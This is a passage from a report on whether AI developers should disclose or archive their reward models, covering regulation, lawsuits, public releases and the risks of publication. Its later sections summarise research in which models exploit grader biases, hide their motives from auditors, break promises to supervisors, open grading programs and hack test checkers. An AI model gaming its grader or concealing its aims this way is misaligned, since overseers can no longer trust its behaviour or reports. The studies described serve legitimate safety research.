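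*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first formal cases under the Act may open against the two companies in December 2026. The cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If its coverage of those models is in doubt, a company would have at least as good a case for keeping regulators away from a reward model that never leaves its servers.

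### The United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new model of this size, they must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. A company could comply without mentioning how it graded the model's answers in training.

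SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule would cover details of a reward model only if the developer had put them in one of the required documents, such as a risk assessment that discussed how a model gamed its grader.

Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering preference data. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the types of labels in any labelled data. For preference data, a developer could probably meet the label requirement by writing only "human preference labels".

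New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed that June required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model. This requirement covered tests of the finished model, not the rewards used in training. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The federal government could still challenge both state laws, since a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws in court.

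The federal government also sets conditions on the language models it buys. Under President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, developers of these models must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. The order lets vendors disclose such judgments through system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, even though a reward model seems an obvious place to look for these judgments.

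The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. Under it, agencies should get at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants to know more can ask what the company did after pretraining and how it tested for bias. The answers might include a description of a reward model, but the agency is unlikely to get the model itself.

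Even with the reward model, an agency would struggle to prove a violation, because the order applies only to judgments that developers encode intentionally. A reward model may give low scores to words for minorities as a side effect of training for harmlessness, as Christian and colleagues suspect. Under the order, such scores would only give the agency a reason to ask for the rater instructions.

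### China

China's rules directly cover the instructions given to data labellers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires these companies to set clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train their labellers and spot-check the labellers' work. Under Article 19, a company under inspection must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

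An inspector can therefore find out what a company told its raters to prefer, which outsiders elsewhere rarely can. The duty to give technical support might even require the company to run the reward model on the inspector's own examples. Ordinarily, though, a company can comply by giving an explanation, and the measures set no retention period for any of this material.

Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 distinguished labels used to teach a model skills from labels used to teach it safety, and called for at least one reviewer to approve every safety label. A national standard on the security of data annotation took effect in November 2025.

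Article 4 of the measures requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so access to the labelling rules helps inspectors check both whether companies are honest about their values and whether they are teaching the ones the state prescribes. In that setting, a reward model may record the government's intentions as much as the developer's.

### The precedent of recommender systems

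Social media companies already have to describe what some of their algorithms favour. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see. These parameters must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and platforms must set them out in plain language in their terms and conditions.

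A platform might write that it ranks posts by which accounts you follow, what you have liked and how recent each post is, and that likes count most because they best predict interest. This is useful, but nobody could tell from it which of two posts would rank higher, or whether the system favours angry posts. A 400-word description of a reward model would have much the same limits.

The Commission has asked for more than these descriptions. In October 2024, it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for information about the design of their recommender systems. In January 2025, while investigating X, it asked the company for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. In January 2026, it ordered X to keep internal documents about its chatbot, Grok, until the end of 2026.

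The Commission evidently needed more than public descriptions for its investigation, and it wasn't confident the records would survive without an order. Users may still find the descriptions helpful, since they want less detail than an investigator does. An order to preserve records can also cover material that no documentation form mentions, but it can't recover anything the company has already deleted.

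### Lawsuits and deletion

A lawsuit can also require a company to keep a reward model. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, a duty known as a litigation hold. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge order measures to repair the harm. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

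In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users. Its duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025.

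That case was about what ChatGPT wrote, so the order covered its outputs. A case about why a chatbot behaves as it does could make the reward model relevant. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that its design choices for GPT-4o fostered their son's dependence on the chatbot. The rewards that shaped GPT-4o are probably relevant to their claim, and deleting them now would be risky for OpenAI.

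Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI launched the update that it withdrew for sycophancy, so the relevant graders are the ones that predate that update.

Litigation holds only partly substitute for an archiving rule. They begin only when a company expects a lawsuit, which may be years after training, and they cover only evidence relevant to that dispute. A confidentiality order may also restrict the evidence to the other side's lawyers and experts, so the public may never see it.

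Data-protection law, by contrast, can limit how long developers keep preference data from users. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose, and people can often demand erasure. A user's thumbs-down on an answer about an illness and the conversation it refers to are both personal data if the company can link them to that user. A company would struggle to justify keeping every rating indefinitely in case an auditor wants it.

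Deleting the conversations may not be enough, because the reward model learned from them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case whether someone could extract the data, and they may order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Regulators could also order a developer to delete a reward model trained on improperly collected ratings.

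The law allows some archiving. The AI Act's ten-year rule conflicts little with the GDPR, because a description of training needs no personal data. The GDPR also lets companies refuse erasure requests when they need the data for legal claims, in some cases when they need it for research, and when EU or national law requires them to keep it. A developer that archives user ratings on its own initiative can't use that last exception, so a legal duty to keep the ratings would protect the archive from erasure requests better than a voluntary promise does.

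## Who has argued for releasing reward models, and what has been released?

No law requires developers to publish their reward models, so those that are public were released voluntarily. Researchers have asked the leading companies for anything from a short report to the full weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have released the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but other developers have released quite a few.

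### What the proposals ask for

The most ambitious proposal circulated among people working on AI safety soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. It calls on companies to publish the weights of their reward models and the comparisons used to train them. The main argument is that making a model helpful and safe takes time and money, and a developer in a hurry is less likely to skip the work if a good reward model is free. Supporters also expected a shared reward model to become better than any private one, because poets could check the syllables in haiku and mathematicians could grade proofs. They thought release was fairly safe, since a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. They also wanted the public to see and choose the values that govern powerful AI.

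Later evidence weakens the cost argument. Malik and colleagues found that a good reward model may hardly help a policy built on a different base model. Publishing the data and settings would therefore probably save other developers more work than publishing the weights.

In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers send text to its reward models and receive scores, while the company kept the weights. Lambert thought this would put less intellectual property at risk than the base models did, since other developers were already training on answers from GPT-4 and Claude. But Lambert also suggested that companies may have held back for fear of helping rivals copy their products.

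Lambert also expected companies to start rewarding models based on users' behaviour, such as whether they closed the tab or asked for a new answer, much as social media feeds do. A reward fitted to such signals measures what keeps people engaged, which may not be what they would say they want. OpenAI took a step in this direction two years later, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, though these ratings are deliberate judgments, unlike the signals Lambert described.

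Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue for "open or partially-open releases" of reward models. Anyone can look for weaknesses in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but outsiders can't test a private reward model this way. A flaw in the reward model could also outlast the chatbot, because the company may reuse the reward model to train the next one. Lambert and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, and searching for strings that score unexpectedly high or low.

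Casper and colleagues want documents from developers, including the loss function and an evaluation report. They chose each item because it could reveal a particular risk. For instance, a description of how the developer selected its raters might show that they were unrepresentative or badly qualified, and an account of how it chose the examples might show that too few were difficult. They point out that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI for similar information in 2023, but only after problems with ChatGPT came to light.

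These proposals date from when a typical assistant had one main reward model. A company could now publish that model and keep its other graders private. Casper and colleagues' request is the easiest to update, because a developer can describe any kind of grader.

Even a developer that wants to publish its preference data may not be free to. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* describes how Lambert's former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, bought preference data and meant to publish it. Legal discussions with the vendors delayed several releases and stopped others. Lambert writes that the Llama 2 team also wanted to reveal its training data, but Meta's lawyers objected. A disclosure rule would therefore work better for future data, because developers could negotiate publication rights before buying it.

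### The democratic argument

Some of the case for release rests on what companies owe the public. It has three premises:

1. Widely used AI systems exercise power over people.
2. People subject to power have a right to know the reasons on which it operates.
3. A reward model contains those reasons.

If all three are true, the public has a claim to see the reward models.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar offers support for the first two premises. Lazar argues that authority depends on publicity, because officials have authority over you partly by virtue of your knowing, or being able to reasonably believe, that they are entitled to it. Those in power therefore owe explanations first to the political community. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to give the community explanations in general, or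 "resources from which to construct an explanation". A reward model might be one of those resources.

The first premise is true of some AI systems more clearly than others. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that a computer system helps to govern people when it settles, implements or enforces the norms that determine how institutions work. This includes systems that private companies use to police online behaviour or control what information people can reach. A model that decides benefit claims clearly governs. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because someone who dislikes its advice can ignore it or use another one. Still, a company that decides which questions its chatbot will answer for hundreds of millions of people has some control over what they can find out. Lambert also cites research showing that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice affected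 users' judgments. People may have good reason to worry about that influence, but it isn't the same as governing.

A company could object to the second premise by saying that it is a private business and owes nobody an explanation. On Lazar's account, this objection fails if the company really is governing. But the premise gives people a right to an explanation, which a company might be able to provide without publishing weights.

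The third premise is much weaker. If an assistant refuses to discuss a medicine and the user asks why, it may be true that the refusal scored 3.1 and the answer scored 2.4, but those numbers don't explain why the refusal scored higher.

Human ratings can contain more of the reasons for a judgment than a reward model's score does. In the data OpenAI released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a rater gave one summary of a football story 5 out of 7 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. The summary's biggest fault, by these scores, was being hard to follow. The rater also noted that it didn't properly cover the teams or the result. A reward model would reduce this to one number. Some newer graders write an assessment before giving a score, which is easier to read, but the written reasons may not be the ones that determined the score.

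A reward model may also encode preferences that nobody intended, as OpenAI's accidental reward for goblins shows. Some of the strongest supporters of access have similar doubts. Lambert and colleagues chose the term "reward model" because the network is better understood as a target for training than as an accurate picture of human values. In a newsletter post, Lambert recommends treating these networks as incomplete models or toys. On this view, outsiders need access because they shouldn't trust what companies say a reward model captures.

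This suggests a better third premise, that a reward model is evidence of whether the reasons a company gives are the ones it trained on. Suppose a company's specification says that its assistant corrects users' mistakes, but its reward model prefers agreement with mistaken users on a third of questions. The company would then need to explain the mismatch. Testing the assistant would show whether it flatters people, but not whether the company's training rewarded flattery. The revised argument is a good reason to let someone independent run such tests on the reward model and publish the results alongside the specification, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights.

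Seeing a company's values also doesn't give the public any power to change them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that training from feedback can't determine what a model's behaviour *should* be. It suggested that people from groups affected by the technology should help define good behaviour and work as raters, which a company could arrange without publishing anything. The summarisation project itself used about 80 contractors. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models wrote the longest ones allowed.

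### What developers have released

The table lists the main early releases. It leaves out many reward models from universities and individual researchers.

| Developer | Reward model | Date | Licence | What the developer trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward model for summaries | September 2020 | Non-standard | A research model that summarises text |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | June 2024 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct |
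| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 2.5 reward models | June 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Tülu 2.5 research assistants |
| Skywork | Skywork-Reward, 8B and 27B | September 2024 | Skywork Community License | No assistant reported |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | September 2024 | Qwen License | Models that solve mathematics problems |
| NVIDIA | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |
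| Alibaba | WorldPM-72B | May 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No assistant reported |

OpenAI's release is easy to overlook because its *Model Card* (2020) describes only the finished 1.3-billion-parameter summariser. But the instructions in the code repository include a command that runs a reward model called "rm4" on a set of summaries and saves a score for each. The accompanying comparisons identify the rater by a code, record which model wrote each summary, and sometimes include how confident the rater was. The release is closer to a usable reward record than anything OpenAI has published about ChatGPT, though it concerns a model that few people ever used.

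The licences differ mainly in what they let companies do. Apache 2.0 allows almost any use, including commercial use. The Llama 3.1 licence requires a company to get Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. The Qwen licence has a similar rule for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. Neither limit would stop an auditor from running the reward model on test questions.

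In June 2025, Christian and colleagues wrote that no major company or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model. The table shows that this was wrong, since it includes releases from NVIDIA and Alibaba, which are major companies, and from the Allen Institute, a leading nonprofit lab. Publication delay doesn't explain the error, because the researchers chose their models from a ranking dated January 14, 2025, and five of the seven releases in the table had appeared by the end of 2024, each with an assistant or summariser that the developer had trained on it. Their study included three reward models from Skywork, part of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, though perhaps they didn't count Skywork as a major lab.

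They were right about the companies with the most widely used assistants. OpenAI's 2020 reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts, so we can learn very little from it about what the company rewarded in ChatGPT. Anthropic published a large set of comparisons in 2022 but not the reward models it trained on them. Meta published the weights of its Llama assistants and described their reward models in some detail, but did not release the reward models.

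### Has anyone released the reward model behind a deployed assistant?

In June 2024, NVIDIA released an assistant, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, and the reward model used to train it, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, under a licence that lets businesses use them. NVIDIA used the reward model to filter training examples and to judge which answers the assistant should learn to prefer. NVIDIA's assistants have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

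The October 2024 pair follows the standard method more closely. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against the public reward model and offered it through its online service. But NVIDIA started from an assistant that Meta had already trained with its own private reward models. An auditor can therefore examine what NVIDIA rewarded in the last stage, but not what Meta rewarded earlier.

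In December 2025, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano together with the reward model used in its training from human feedback. The reward model is a large language model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, that writes a comparison of two answers and then scores them. It supplied only some of the reward, because programs checked answers in other parts of the training.

Alibaba's mathematics model shows how much the missing parts can matter. Its developers combined the reward model's score with a program that checked the final answer:

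total reward = sigmoid(0.5 × score) + c − 1

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the sigmoid function maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer therefore earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, whatever score the reward model gives it. Someone who downloaded only the reward model might find that it scores some elegant but wrong solutions above correct ones and conclude that training encouraged them. Alibaba published this formula, so a careful reader can avoid that mistake.

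A developer can also use someone else's public reward model. One example is Apertus, an assistant that Swiss public universities released in September 2025. Its developers trained it partly with a reward model from Skywork, but only on uncontroversial questions, according to a passage from their technical report quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What would it take for AI to be open?*. For controversial questions, they had a language model grade answers against a written charter based on Swiss values. They evidently didn't want to rely on a borrowed reward model for contested subjects.

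Some reward models behind deployed assistants are public, but as far as outsiders can tell, those behind the assistants most people use are not. The developers that publish their reward models also tend to have less to lose by doing so. NVIDIA, for example, earns most of its money from chips that other companies need to train and run models, so it benefits when more companies do that.

### What release has made possible

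The public release of reward models has let researchers compare them systematically. The Allen Institute launched RewardBench, the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, in March 2024. Each test item contains a question, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. The subjects include ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. Christian and colleagues credit the leaderboard with encouraging academics and open-source developers to build more reward models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) lists several later benchmarks that extend it, including PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

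This activity has taught researchers more about reward models in general than about the ones companies use. Of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied, seven came from individuals or small research groups. All ten were built on base models from Google or Meta. An outsider who audits one of them mostly learns about a small team's choices and whatever the reward model inherited from its base model.

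Releasing a reward model together with its assistant is more useful to researchers than releasing the reward model alone. The audits of public reward models did not include training an assistant, but Apertus's developers have already done that expensive step. They published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights, and the Skywork reward model is also public. An auditor could look for a bias in the reward model, then compare Apertus before and after the relevant stage of training to see whether the same bias grew. The result would be hard to interpret on controversial questions, where a different grader was used, but it could show whether a bias such as a preference for confident wording carried over.

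### How transparency indices score reward models

Indexes that rank companies by openness could give them a reason to release reward models, but the main ones barely cover the subject. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, none of which mentions reward models. One indicator is whether a developer clearly describes the learning objective of each training stage. A company could probably earn that point by writing that it trained the assistant to get high scores from a model of human preferences, without revealing what those preferences were.

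A more useful indicator covers the instructions the developer gave to the people who produced its five largest sources of new human-generated data. If preference data counts as one of those sources, a developer would have to disclose its rater instructions to score the point. Two more indicators cover which behaviours the developer permits or forbids and how it wants the model to respond, but a published specification would satisfy those.

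The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the set of companies had changed. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The index also gives little or no credit to the developers that have released reward models. The Allen Institute has no score because the index excludes nonprofits, and NVIDIA declined to take part. Alibaba scored only 26, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the centre that helps run the index. Publishing two large reward models apparently did nothing to raise Alibaba's score, though it may well deserve a low one for its secrecy about other things.

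The European Open Source AI Index has no criterion for reward models either, but it assesses whether developers have documented and published the data used to train the version of a model that people use, which could include preference data. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the index scores this data separately from pretraining data because developers often publish it but keep pretraining data private. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes a similar approach, based on whether a model's weights are available and how well its developer documents the data and methods.

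Other assessments focus on what happens after a model is released. In 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The review covered topics such as how developers share usage information and report incidents, but not what they rewarded in training.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index could fix its omission by adding two indicators. The first would measure whether a developer discloses every kind of grader it used and how much each counted. The second would measure whether anyone outside the company can obtain scores from those graders. A developer could satisfy the second without publishing the graders' weights.

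## What harm could publishing a reward model do?

The usual objection to publishing a reward model is that people, or AI systems, could use it to earn high scores they don't deserve. Publication could also help attackers and competitors, expose the people whose judgments went into the model, and give politicians particular scores to attack. Some of these harms have followed releases of other systems, and the rest are guesses.

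### Gaming by people

Website owners have long written their pages to suit what they know or suspect about search engines' ranking formulas. If a reward model were public, writers could tailor text to its scores in the same way.

Writers would benefit from tailoring their text to a published reward model only if its scores affected how that text was used. In ordinary training, the reward model scores only the assistant's answers. The most likely exception is data filtering, in which a developer uses a reward model to choose training data, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. If a developer filtered web pages this way, a mattress company could reword its product pages to score highly, and a future assistant would be more likely to learn from them. Nobody appears to have documented this.

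In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg ask when disclosing an algorithm really leads to people gaming it. Governments and companies often claim that disclosure would have this effect. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, keeps secret the formula it uses to pick tax returns for audit and the resulting scores.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming is harmful only if the algorithm relies on a loose proxy, people can change that proxy fairly easily, and the changes lead to worse decisions. A loose proxy is a measure that only roughly tracks what the decision-maker cares about. For an employer, how well candidates did in a very similar job is a tight proxy, while how energetic they seem in the interview is a loose one.

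A reward model easily meets the first two conditions, since its scores track quality loosely and rewording a text takes almost no effort. Whether it meets the third depends on what writers change. Readers would gain if writers learned that a reward model favours answers with sources and added real ones, but they would be worse off if writers exploited the Skywork model's preference for unsourced quotations from named officials.

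Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complexity makes machine-learning systems hard to game, because people can't work out which changes would help them. This protection disappears once anyone can download the weights, because a writer can then score a thousand drafts and keep the best one without understanding the network. Their argument is therefore a good reason to publish descriptions of a reward model, but it gives little reason to think that publishing the model itself is safe.

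Twitter set a precedent on March 31, 2023, when it published much of the code that recommends posts. Within days, the public could also see the weights in its main ranking formula. A network predicted how likely a reader was to respond to a post in each of ten ways, and the formula multiplied each prediction by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the author then engaged with 75, and a report to moderators −369. So a 10% chance of a like added 0.05 points, and a 0.1% chance of a reply that the author engaged with added 0.075.

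Marketers soon turned the weights into advice, such as answering everyone who replies to you. Some misread the formula, which uses predictions about one reader and doesn't count the likes a post already has. Nobody seems to have measured whether the advice worked or made Twitter worse.

The evidence is slightly better for a different kind of gaming, in which groups of accounts block, mute and report someone together to lower that person's reputation score. According to an entry for the published Twitter code in a public database of software flaws, attackers did this in March and April 2023. The code came out on the last day of March, so some of the attacks probably began without it. Publication may have helped attackers, but it also let outsiders find the weakness and describe it precisely.

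To limit gaming, supporters of release have suggested that developers publish the reward model used in training but keep a second one secret for testing. Text tailored to the public model should then score badly on the hidden one, and the developer would notice.

But the hidden model can detect only the mistakes it doesn't share with the public one, and two reward models trained from the same base model on similar comparisons will share many. A developer could deliberately make the hidden model different. If the developer then used the hidden scores to decide which version of its assistant to release, a model the public couldn't see would help determine how the product behaves. Making the two models more different would help the developer detect gaming, but the public model would then reveal less about what the developer selected for.

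Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls a feeling that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg treat the decision-maker as an agent who is supposed to serve the public but may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They propose a presumption in favour of further disclosure when there are large disparities between social groups or when errors mostly go in one direction. The decision-maker could try to rebut that presumption.

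They are writing about algorithms that make decisions about people, which reward models usually don't do, but the test could still be useful here. A developer whose reward model gave very low scores to words for minorities would have to explain why it shouldn't disclose more, and a general warning about gaming wouldn't be enough.

### Gaming by models

Language models learn from public text, so a future model could learn about the reward model used to train it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested what a model might do with that knowledge. They built a model with 52 false beliefs, and Kocher and colleagues later examined a version of it with Diff Mining.

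The team had Claude write 522,670 documents, including news stories and company memos, about an invented Oxford study. The fictional study had found 52 biases in reward models across the industry, such as penalising health advice that told people to see a doctor. The team gave Claude a background description stressing that users did not share these preferences.

The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents. The probability it gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 42% to 90%. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by having it imitate examples and then by reinforcement learning. They left the other five out of this training. Those five included putting a colour word in every answer in Spanish and ending discussions of law by urging the user to call 911 about any crime they had witnessed.

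The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it could. The starting rates are above zero because some of these behaviours, such as leaving climate change out of an answer about the environment, also occur by chance.

| Stage | The 47 rewarded biases | The 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
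| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly. This depended on the documents. When the researchers skipped them but kept the later training, exploitation of the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%.

A few examples of the held-out biases may have slipped into the imitation data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran a version without the imitation stage, and exploitation of the held-out biases still rose.

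Reading about a reward model can change a model's behavior even before training rewards it for using the information. The table doesn't show this because the researchers put a special tag in front of each document. The tag was partly meant to keep the model from reproducing the documents unprompted, but it also kept the information from affecting ordinary answers. When the researchers left out the tag, which real web pages don't have, the documents alone made the model exploit the biases more often.

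Marks and colleagues also tested biases that were absent from the model's training. They gave it several news articles, one of which described a new bias, and asked a question about a different article. The fully trained model was clearly more likely to adopt a bias attributed to reward models than one attributed to mathematicians or other groups. The original model showed barely any difference. An assistant with this tendency and access to the web could pick up a newly published bias long after its training ended.

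Outsiders might not notice, either. The researchers trained the model to conceal its motives, and a team that could only chat with it failed to find them in more than 70 researcher-hours. Three teams that also had the model's weights and training data found them, one in 90 minutes.

Models can learn to exploit graders without any documents. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. After researchers trained OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to exploit some of the flaws, the models exploited others more often, even when nobody asked them to cheat.

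### Does ordinary training produce reward-seeking?

Marks and colleagues deliberately rewarded their model for exploiting biases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research looked for the same tendency in a model from a real training run. They call it reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model has learned about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

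They train two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite content. One copy learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

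If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the users would have a negative gap.

The design depends on the users' opposing preference. In early tests, the researchers planted only one party's preference, and the models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions and used them, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

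To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, but it also leaves some doubt about the method.

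They then tested four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew during training. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The gap with the grader grew clearly on two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed on the other two.

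A further experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader prefers finished tasks, leadership prefers honesty | Grader prefers honesty, leadership prefers finished tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
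| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned from the planted documents that the grader preferred finished tasks as it did afterward. It became honest only when the documents described a grader that preferred honesty. OpenAI's post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

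Training that rewarded cheating made the gap much larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. Similar training raised the gap in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 from 2 points to only 15. Højmark and colleagues note that Redwood had already noticed the Kimi model taking to cheating less readily.

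In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), a researcher who posts as vigji reported trying to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of this model from before and after reinforcement learning, so anyone can compare them.

This is encouraging, but Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to become reward-seeking, or it may not have absorbed the planted documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and settings many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. But their evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model. We don't yet know whether o3 or Olmo 3 is more typical.

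### From planted documents to a real publication

None of these experiments involved publishing a reward model. For a real publication to have the same effect on a later model, several things would have to happen:

1. The later model's training data would have to include readable information about the reward model. A file of weights wouldn't normally be in the training text, but rubrics, audit reports and news stories could be.
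2. The information would have to be common enough for the model to learn it. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents for each preference they planted, and Marks and colleagues used over half a million. A real release might inspire a few dozen articles among trillions of words.
3. The model would have to connect the information to its own grader. The invented Oxford study made this easy because it covered more than 500 reward models from 20 companies.
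4. The grader would have to still have the bias. If the developer had fixed it, exploiting it would earn nothing, and training might well discourage it.
5. The model would have to act on what it had learned, as the late o3 checkpoint did and Olmo 3 apparently did not.

The second and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet, and the developer controls the fourth. Publishing the weights of a reward model that nobody uses any more therefore carries little risk of this kind. Publishing the rubrics of a grader still in use carries much more, especially with a list of its known faults, but readable rubrics and lists of faults are also the most useful things for the public to see.

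It also means that an audit report could do more harm than the weights it describes. Anyone can already read that a popular Skywork reward model gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces and invented details. If future models exploit such preferences, keeping reward models private won't stop them as long as auditors publish what they find.

Keeping everything secret wouldn't prevent gaming either. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find its grader's weaknesses by trial and error, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, so publication would only help it find them sooner. In up to a third of attempts on some tests, the o3 checkpoints also searched for the grading program or opened it. If a model in training had internet access and its reward model were public, it might download the reward model and try out answers on it. This is conjecture, and a developer could prevent the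 download by cutting off internet access during training.

### Misuse

A reward model can help attackers search for harmful outputs, because it puts a number on how good or bad a text is.

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows that a reward model contains information about what its developer wants to avoid. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that.

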